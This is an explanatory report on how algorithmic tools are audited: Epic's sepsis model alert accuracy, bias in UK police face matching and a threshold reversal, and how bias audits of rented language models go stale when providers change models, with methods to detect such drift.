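These results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because version 2 is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means the model would give advance warning in about 42% of all cases.

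An analysis of 22 earlier studies of Epic's tools, covered by TechTarget, found that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models and pointed to the four-system validation of version 2. That is a reasonable defence of the new model, but it doesn't resolve concerns about the old model's performance at hospitals that still use it.

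### Why most alerts are still wrong

At MetroHealth, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.92, yet only one alert in five was right. The reason is that most patients don't have sepsis. Take 10,000 encounters with MetroHealth's rates:

- Sepsis occurs in 1.8%, or 180 encounters. With 60% sensitivity, the model flags 108 of them.
- The other 9,820 patients don't have sepsis. With 96% specificity, the model wrongly flags 4% of them, or about 393.
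- Staff receive 501 alerts, of which 108 are right. That is about 22%.

The study's own figure is 20%, and the difference comes from rounding the specificity.

The 4% false-positive rate produces many false alerts because it applies to a group more than 50 times as large as the group with sepsis. If 6.4% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis, as at OHSU, about half the alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. OHSU's higher sepsis rate is also why its positive predictive value was higher than MetroHealth's despite its lower AUROC.

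The evaluations so far count each patient once. On a ward, however, the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 288 over a three-day stay, and any of them can set off an alert. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They ran version 2 of the model silently in 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston.

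First they judged each patient by a single score: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

The researchers then made an assessment every hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

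Part of the difference comes from how long patients stayed. Half of those without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the model had few chances to raise a false alert about them. The per-patient method also does not count false alerts the model raised long before a patient developed sepsis.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting the model for a few hours after each one, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. An early false alert may mute the model during the hours when the patient is becoming septic.

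These figures may be worse than a well-prepared hospital would see, because Tufts tested the general version of the model without training it on local patients. In the four-system study, which used locally trained models and a different calculation, the AUROC for individual scores was 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour period. Staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Over a whole stay the number fell to between four and eight, so the score may work better for choosing patients for a watch list than as an alarm.

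The number of staff available to respond also affects which model is best. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used records from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, which were considering replacing simple rules with Epic's score. It found that a model with a higher AUROC can do less good when staff capacity is limited. Suppose a nurse can assess 20 patients a day. A model that gets better at ranking healthy patients below slightly ill ones will have a higher AUROC, but the nurse will still see the same 20 people.

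These accuracy figures don't measure whether version 2 saves lives. The four-system study was not designed to measure deaths or other outcomes, and its researchers call for studies that do.

### How many hospitals test models on their own patients

In August 2025, nearly three years after version 2 came out, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it for live predictions. More than 100 organisations still used version 1. Three months earlier the company had counted 78 organisations on version 2 and 125 on version 1, so hospitals were slowly switching.

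The validation studies don't explain why hospitals have delayed switching from version 1. To switch, a hospital has to match its own records to the new model's inputs, train the model and choose a new threshold. Version 1 keeps producing scores in the meantime, so a hospital can easily put this work off.

National surveys give some idea of how often hospitals check such models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed answers from more than 2,000 US hospitals each year. The share using predictive AI in their patient records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The survey asked the hospitals using it how many of their models they had evaluated with data from their own hospital or health system.

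| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored at least a few models after introducing them | Not asked | 79% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after introducing them | Not asked | 58% |

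Local testing is therefore more common than the history of the sepsis model might suggest, and it is becoming more thorough. Still, in 2024 about three in ten of these hospitals did not report testing most of their models for accuracy, and about four in ten did not report following up on most of them once they were in use.

The survey may overstate how well hospitals test their models. Only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024, and one senior person, often the chief information officer, usually answered for each. About 15% didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy. The survey didn't measure the quality of the tests, so a brief check several years ago could count as much as a six-month silent trial. A test elsewhere in the same health system also counted, even though version 1 of the sepsis model had performed differently across nine hospitals in one network.

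In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals that used predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. The share among independent hospitals was 44% in 2023.

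## Police face matching in the United Kingdom: a test finds bias and the tool stays in use

Police officers in the United Kingdom still search with their national face-matching algorithm, although police chiefs have known since autumn 2024 that it picks out the wrong person more often for some groups than for others.

The algorithm is part of the Police National Database, through which forces share records. The Home Office, the department responsible for policing, added face searching to the database in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, according to its *Summary* (2025). The company Cognitec supplies the software. Officers run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain.

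### How a search produces a suspect

An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera. The software compares this "probe" with the custody images and gives each pair a similarity score. It returns the best matches that score above a threshold. A trained operator looks through these candidates and passes any likely match to an investigating officer.

Suppose three custody images score 0.88, 0.82 and 0.76, and only the second shows the person in the probe image. At a threshold of 0.8, the operator sees the right person and one wrong one. Raising the threshold to 0.85 leaves only the wrong person, and at 0.9 the list is empty. Over many searches, a higher threshold removes most of the false matches but also some correct leads.

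A false match can make someone a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The person at risk is usually someone police once detained, not the person in the probe image.

### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned a test of the algorithm, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The laboratory, which specialises in measurement, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The photographs included selfies, phone pictures and custody-style portraits. The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men).

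In 3,513 searches the database included a portrait of the volunteer, so a correct match was possible. In another 3,914 the laboratory left that portrait out, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match.

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches with a false match when the person was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
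| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The laboratory compared false matches between groups at 0.8. The rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, and it was also higher for people under 42 than for older ones. Combining ethnicity and sex shows where the errors were concentrated:

| Group | False matches at 0.85 | At 0.80 | At 0.75 |
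|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

News reports said that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. That ratio is approximate. The test included only 60 Black women, and the margin of error for their false match rate runs from about 5% to 15%. The rate for white women is based on very few false matches. But the gap between white volunteers and the Black and Asian volunteers was much too large to be explained by chance.

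A very high threshold creates a different inequality. At 0.9 the algorithm made no false matches, but it found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

The laboratory chose 0.8 because the differences in false matches were visible there, and its report doesn't identify 0.8 as the setting police use. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, refused to tell journalists what the police setting was. The Home Office did state that the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm didn't reach that rate at 0.85. The police setting was therefore probably around 0.8 or lower, where the differences in false matches are large.

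### Why the overall figures hid the differences

The "over 99%" figure covers only searches for people who are in the database. It would be just as high if the software returned an innocent stranger every time the person was absent. With no threshold, the software does this, because it always returns the closest faces it has. Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and accuracy was almost identical for every group.

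The average false-match rate is also misleading, because it depends on whose faces the police search for. The 2.7% comes from a test with similar numbers of volunteers from each group. But police arrest figures that the laboratory used elsewhere in its report are 69% white men and only 1% Black women. If probes followed those figures, the overall rate at 0.8 would be:

overall rate = Σ (group's share of searches × group's false-match rate) ≈ 0.6%

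With an overall rate of 0.6%, the rate for Black women would still be 9.9%, and Asian men would account for 7% of the searches but about 70% of those that returned a false match. A police chief who saw only the overall rate might reasonably think the tool was safe. A breakdown by ethnicity alone would still not show the difference between Black women and Black men, since the 5.5% for Black volunteers combines a high rate for women with a low one for men.

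These percentages don't directly estimate what happens in real searches. The national database holds about 100 times as many images as the test did, which gives the algorithm many more chances to find a lookalike. Its demographic mix is also different. If the custody images follow the arrest figures, they include about 13 million images of white men, over 400 times as many as in the test, but only about six times as many images of Black women as in the test. False matches are probably more common in practice for everyone, and the gap between the groups may be narrower. The laboratory notes that the make-up of a database can affect the differences between groups.

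### A threshold raised and then lowered

Home Office tests in 2022 gave the first warning about the 2021 upgrade. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but also more false matches for women than for men, and that its performance varied across racial groups.

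The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in winter 2023 to understand any bias and decide what to buy next, rather than in response to a known wrongful arrest. At the time, it was also working to increase the number of face searches significantly.

Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal NPCC documents, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later police inspection, the NPCC told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. The two accounts are compatible if the NPCC first ordered the increase in October. In both, forces had only weeks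 to try the higher threshold.

According to the NPCC documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that gave officers a potential match to look into, from 56% to 14%.

This is a much bigger loss than the laboratory's results would suggest, since the algorithm found the right person in 92% of the test searches even at 0.9. One explanation is that the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while a blurred image from a camera may get a low score even when the match is correct. The other is that many of the 420 lost leads were false matches, in which case removing them was the purpose of the change. Both are probably true to some extent, but the published figures don't show how many of the lost leads were correct.

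The police could have sampled the leads that disappeared and checked which ones further investigation had confirmed. Instead they relied on complaints from forces. Biometric Update reports that inspectors later found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much face searches helped to solve crimes. The laboratory had measured the bias carefully, but the case for lowering the threshold rested on a benefit that the forces had not measured well.

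Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the London police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The police had a stronger argument, which is that a missed match can leave a violent offender free. But to weigh that harm against the harm to people wrongly matched, they needed to know how many correct matches the higher threshold had prevented.

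The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, about 15 months after police chiefs learned of the bias. Its summary did not mention that the NPCC had raised the threshold and lowered it again. Those changes became public the following week through the newspaper investigation.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had not known about the bias either. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of it only the week before. She called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the regulator was still discussing the matter with the Home Office in March 2026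 and wanted every force to test routinely for bias, including bias from the choice of images in a watchlist.

### Officers as the safeguard

Officials defend the tool by saying that the algorithm doesn't decide anything. A trained operator and an investigating officer both examine each potential match, and they must find other evidence before they act on it. The Home Office says these safeguards existed before the test, and that police have since reissued the training and guidance. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

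This defence has some force, because a person wrongly suggested as a match suffers little harm if the operator rejects the suggestion. The laboratory's own definition allows a system to count as equitable if differences between groups make no practical difference to the people affected. But the laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its report has no evidence on whether operators reject false matches, or whether they do so equally well for every group. Rejecting them is also hard, because the software has picked the faces most like the suspect's from millions, and automation bias may lead an operator to accept a wrong one.

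The best evidence on this came in November 2026 from His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* credits the police with taking steps to deal with the bias, but calls for more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. Some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate a match. Inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

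In a Home Office survey published alongside the inspection, nearly two-thirds of the database users who replied couldn't recall receiving any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 779 people replied, 13% of those eligible, so the result may not represent all users.

The checks on the officers were patchy too. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face-search records. According to NPCC figures quoted by LBC, two forces audited the required 1% and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none.

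With records like these, the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that there were none. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, cites the earlier wrongful arrests of two men, one held by police for nine hours and the other taken to court. The inspectors couldn't establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces locally, had also found no evidence of harm to individuals, but Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* quotes their view that this was "more by luck than design".

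### A replacement due in 2027

Officials also defend the tool by saying that a better algorithm is on its way. The version in the database dates from 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had updated its software several times by December 2025. The Home Office chose to change supplier, and announced that month that it had bought a new algorithm. It planned to begin operational tests early in 2026 and expected police to be using the algorithm that year.

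That timetable has slipped. The Home Office said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, that forces could start to introduce the new algorithm "from next year". Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* identifies it as MBSS, made by Idemia. The inspectors recommended a deadline of December 2027 for the Home Office to set up the national system that will use it. If that takes until the deadline, police will have kept using the old algorithm for more than three years after their chiefs learned of the bias.

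The Home Office's description of the replacement has also become less careful. In December 2025 it said police could use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026 it was calling the algorithm "without bias". The first claim is narrower, and for false matches it was also true of the old algorithm at a threshold of 0.85, where the laboratory found no statistically significant differences. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the rates are equal, especially when a test produces only a few false matches.

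The new algorithm will be an improvement if it still gives officers enough correct leads at a setting that treats the groups alike. The Home Office says the test results will inform its choice of settings and operator training. But forces could again ask for a lower threshold if they get fewer leads.

The government plans a law that would require independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. To do that job, the watchdog would need to know which threshold police are using and when they change it.

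## Language models rented from a provider: audits that expire when the model changes

UK police forces know which company supplies their face-matching software, and their national council sets the threshold for a match. A company that builds a hiring tool on a rented language model has less control. Its software sends each job application to a provider such as OpenAI or Google, along with the name of the model to use, and receives an answer. The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can change or replace it without touching the customer's software.

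Some model names are aliases, which providers redirect to newer models over time. Others refer to a fixed version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated release of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An auditor can test the model behind either kind of name on a given day, but the provider decides how long the result stays true. The customer may not notice a change, especially if it can't check the model's output against later outcomes. A bank can eventually compare a vendor's credit scores with defaults, but an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done.

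### Version drift and product drift

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rented model can change. One is version drift, in which the provider serves the same model differently, for example with new hardware, default settings or safety filters. OpenAI's documentation warns that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter the same model's output. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but a new safety filter.

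Product drift occurs when the provider retires a model or serves a different one under the same name. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but customers who read only the model's answers had no way of knowing about it.

### The same startup pitch, a year apart

To find out how such changes affect an audit, Facchini asked language models to act as venture capitalists and decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much in euros. Every prompt gave the same pitch for an AI tool for learning languages, but the founder's name and university varied. Each of the 36 names suggested a gender and one of six origins. Of the six universities, Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua counted as elite, while Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology were less famous universities in the same countries.

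There were 216 possible founders. Each model assessed every founder 25 times per pitch, which took 5,400 calls. The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. The second, in September 2026, covered six, and a third followed in October with six different pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls over 13 months.

In the first round, GPT-4.1 gave the average founder about €121,000, and founders from elite universities got €16,950 more than the others. A year later, under the same fixed model name, the gap was €12,966. Facchini also reports these gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual amounts vary. The elite-university effect fell from 0.47 to 0.37 on this scale, on which 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Other effects changed more. In 2025, founders with French names received more than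 those with White American names (d = 0.30), but in 2026 they had no advantage.

The certainty of these changes depends on what counts as a separate observation. If each of the 5,400 answers counts, the fall in the elite premium is unlikely to be chance. But the answers involve only 36 names. In a stricter analysis that treats the names as the sample, none of the nine effects Facchini measured shows a clear change on its own, though the nine together did change. If nothing had really changed, a difference that large would occur about once in 200 studies.

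The prompts from the two years are identical character for character, so the wording can't explain the change. However, the 2025 records don't identify the model used, so the cause could have been version drift or an unannounced replacement.

### What became of the four models

GPT-4.1 was the only one of the original four models that Facchini could test again. The second round also included a successor model from each of the four providers.

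| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Elite premium in 2025 | Successor's elite premium in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | €16,950 | €24,987 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Together AI, the host, withdrew it from its shared service on 14 May 2026 | €31,421 | €75,055 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
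| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 (Mistral Large 2512) |

These averages count a rejected founder as receiving nothing, which matters most for DeepSeek. Its old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who did receive money, the elite premium fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who kept checking only the size of investments would report a large improvement, even though founders from ordinary universities had become much less likely than elite founders to be funded at all.

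Mistral's models show another problem with carrying over an old measure. The premium in euros fell slightly, possibly by chance, but Cohen's d more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51. The new model's amounts varied much less (a standard deviation of €39,000, down from €106,000), so a similar gap in euros produced a larger d. A company with a limit in euros and a regulator with a limit on d could reach opposite conclusions about the new model.

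Any change in the table could be due to the new model, the passing of a year, or both. Facchini tested GPT-4.1 and its successor on the same day in 2026, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, the difference between their elite premiums could be due to chance.

The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Elite founders did better in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers. In October, six models also judged pitches for other products, such as delivery software, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The premium for elite founders was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and statistically clear in 33. The other three all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

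### When audit evidence expires

Facchini turns these results into a theory called "evidence anchoring". It depends on whether a bias belongs to a single model or to a whole class of models, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. It also depends on whether the organisation accountable for the tool controls changes to the model. If a company runs a model on its own computers, an audit should stay valid until the company changes something. If it rents a model with a bias that many models share, the bias can remain while the audit's figures go out of date.

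One proposed remedy is to audit successive models from a provider as a class. That would probably have given a reliable warning about elite universities, but many acceptance criteria depend on the size of an effect. A fund that tolerated a premium of up to €15,000 would have rejected GPT-4.1 in 2025 and accepted it in 2026.

The theory needs more testing. The paper is a single-author preprint, released before peer review, and covers one task. Facchini put the theory into its current form after seeing the data from the first two rounds, and tested only the combination of a shared bias and a rented model. Facchini also chose a favourable case, the elite premium, because the effect had to be large and present in every model. A subtler bias might not persist in the same way. Facchini discloses that Claude, Anthropic's model, drafted substantial parts of the text and helped to classify the providers'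 documents. Claude Fable 5.1 was also one of the models studied.

The only year-long evidence on version drift comes from GPT-4.1. When Facchini repeated the test after five weeks, the model's elite premium barely moved, from d = 0.37 to 0.38, which makes the change over the year look real. But GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over the same five weeks, and had drifted from 0.27 to 0.42 within a single run. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so nobody knows how much variation is normal.

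The evidence therefore supports a new audit whenever a provider replaces a model. There is weaker evidence that a fixed version changes enough in a year to overturn an audit's conclusion. A 2025 finding that GPT-4.1 favoured elite founders would still have been correct in 2026, and the data rule out a change of 0.2 or more in that effect.

### Notice periods and contract terms

A customer could plan a new audit if providers always announced changes well in advance. In October 2026, Facchini examined the documentation and terms of use of the five providers and Together AI.

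| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 is still available, with no retirement before September 2027 |
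| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | It published a removal date for DeepSeek V3.1 but no date of notice |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice their documentation describes. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't say why it shortened the notice for GPT-4.1.

The standard contracts don't guarantee any of these periods. Anthropic's 60 days, for example, are in its documentation, which it can edit, but not in its commercial terms. Google's terms let it discontinue a service at any time without liability. Mistral promises "reasonable" notice without giving a number of days. OpenAI lets customers leave if it materially reduces what a service can do, but that doesn't help an employer whose tool needs a model right away. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

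The same gap can exist between an employer and the vendor of its hiring tool. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns in-house lawyers that a vendor may substitute a new model after the customer approves the product, and that existing contracts may not give the customer adequate notice or a real right to assess the change. It advises them to keep every change notice with a record of what their company decided.

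A useful clause would guarantee a period when the old and new models are both available, as well as advance notice. An employer that gets 90 days' notice but can't use the new model until the old one disappears can't run the same applications through both and compare the results. An overlap of a few weeks would help its auditor more than a longer notice period. The employer would also want every answer labelled with the version that produced it, so that it can reconstruct a disputed decision. For high-risk uses in Europe, the AI Act requires suppliers to share information with the maker of the final system, but on Facchini's reading it sets no notice period for a change of model.

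### Recording versions and repeating prompts

A customer can start by asking for a fixed version of the model and storing the model name returned with each answer. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitoring system that uses a rented language model to score search and recommendation results. The system's developers worry that the provider could change the model without notice, so after every run the system records the time, the model's identity and the average scores, then compares them with earlier runs.

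An organisation can't rely on a model's name alone to tell whether the model has changed since an audit. Facchini found that Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from an effect size of d = 0.71 to d = 0.88 between September and October 2026, although the model name in its responses stayed the same. The provider may not know about a change either. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving software degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before the company found them.

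Customers can look for such changes by resending the same test prompts and comparing the answers. Language models often choose among possible answers partly at random, so one different answer means little. Suppose a hiring tool recommends an invented applicant in 8 of 10 tries in January and 3 of 10 in March. To see whether chance could explain the drop, an analyst can run a permutation test, which pools the 20 answers and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 10. The groups differ by five or more recommendations in about 7% of the splits, so the drop could easily be chance. If the tool had instead recommended the applicant in 16 of 20 tries in January and 6 of 20 in March, the proportions would be the same, but a gap that large would appear in only 0.4% of splits.

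Frequent testing creates false alarms. A company that tests every hour and reacts to any result expected less than 5% of the time from an unchanged model would get about 438 alarms a year even if the model never changed. The company needs a stricter threshold or a method that builds up evidence over several tests.

### From occasional comparisons to continuous monitoring

Researchers first documented changes in rented language models by comparing the same models at two points in time. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compared commercial services with the original models they claimed to offer. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so the researchers could run four of them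 and compare the answers with those from 31 services. They found statistically significant differences in 11 of the services.

Providers have a reason to substitute smaller or compressed models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that these cost less to run and respond faster. But a difference in outputs doesn't prove that a provider has made such a substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same model can produce quite different outputs on different serving software, which can mislead tests that compare outputs.

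These comparisons took many prompts, which made frequent checks expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some providers show customers the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these values. They fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers averaged each token's values over several requests and compared the averages from two periods:

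S = (1/n) × Σ |average in period 1 − average in period 2|

n is the number of tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.55 and another's from −1.20 to −1.05, S is (0.05 + 0.15) ÷ 2, or 0.10. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a value this large.

At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks with this method would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a model at a particular provider, for more than four months. They counted only abrupt jumps, at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level, and found 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nearly all the suspected changes involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to be more stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply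 and two said they couldn't share details.

This method needs endpoints that return the probabilities, and only 23% of those the researchers could reach did. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by looking for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the model's response. They set randomness to its minimum, so the model normally gives the same first token every time. On these prompts it still alternates between the two, and even a tiny change to the model can make it give the same one every time.

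Suppose a customer has five such prompts, each with an even chance of producing either of two tokens. If the model hasn't changed, the probability that three tries at one prompt all give the same token is 1 in 4, and the probability that this happens for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. Such a result is good evidence of a change, and the test takes 15 very short requests.

Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at 8 of the 53 endpoints they monitored in this way. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, where the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint a year.

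A slower approach compares whole sets of short answers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests every few hours and convert the answers into numbers that represent their meaning. They add up the evidence from successive rounds to reduce false alarms. In trials on their own computers, they changed the model, its serving software, its compression and its randomness setting. The monitor detected each change in the next round, except for a small adjustment to randomness, which took 18 rounds. The researchers built the monitor themselves, so an independent trial would help, but the provider Parasail confirmed one real detection in December 2025, when it told them that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

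Parasail's hardware switch changed the answers enough for a statistical test to detect, but such an alarm doesn't show whether the switch changed who would get a job interview. A hiring company could use a cheap monitor to trigger its own test, with invented applications that are identical apart from the applicant's name. It should also run that test occasionally without an alarm, because a model could give the same reply to "x" and still treat applicants differently.

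### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 sets a deadline for the next audit whether or not the model changes. Employers and employment agencies may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. The audit must have taken place no more than a year before the tool is used, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

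Suppose a recruiter's tool ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash and passed its audit on 14 September 2026. Google assigned that name to a different model 24 days later, but the recruiter could still rely on the audit until September 2027. If the tool had recommended 30% of white applicants and 27% of Black applicants during the audit, the published summary would show a ratio of 0.9. The new model might still recommend 30% of white applicants but only 22% of Black applicants, which would lower the ratio to 0.73, and applicants would still see the old figure.

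The audits are also narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that they measure only disparate impact by race and gender, meaning differences in outcomes between these groups, whether or not the employer intended them. They would not detect a preference for elite universities unless it led to different outcomes by race or gender.

The city has struggled to establish whether employers had audits at all. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement, which he called "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while DCWP had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

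DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have little reason to complain. The comptroller also found that DCWP inadequately handled the complaints it did receive.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the comptroller made 13 recommendations and DCWP agreed to adopt most of them. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* reported in November 2026 that the department had gained money and staff and was enforcing its laws more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. That should help it find employers without an audit. However, even perfect enforcement of the yearly audit rule wouldn't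 catch an employer whose recent audit describes a model that no longer exists.

Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has instead prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. Employers there are responsible for the tool's current behaviour, so they have a reason to test it again after a change. But rejected applicants still have to find out that something went wrong, and a published audit can help them, so the two approaches would work better together.

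### What repeated audits cost a small firm

The model's answers make up a small part of the cost of a repeat audit. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1 ($3 per million tokens read and $12 per million written), 5,400 calls with a prompt of about 250 tokens would cost around $5. Real job applications are longer, but 8,000 of them at 2,000 tokens each would still cost about $50.

A small firm has no reason to save money by running a small test. If a tool recommends about 30% of applicants and the firm tests 400 applications from each of two groups, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 6 percentage points. With 4,000 applications from each group, the gap from chance falls to about 2 points.

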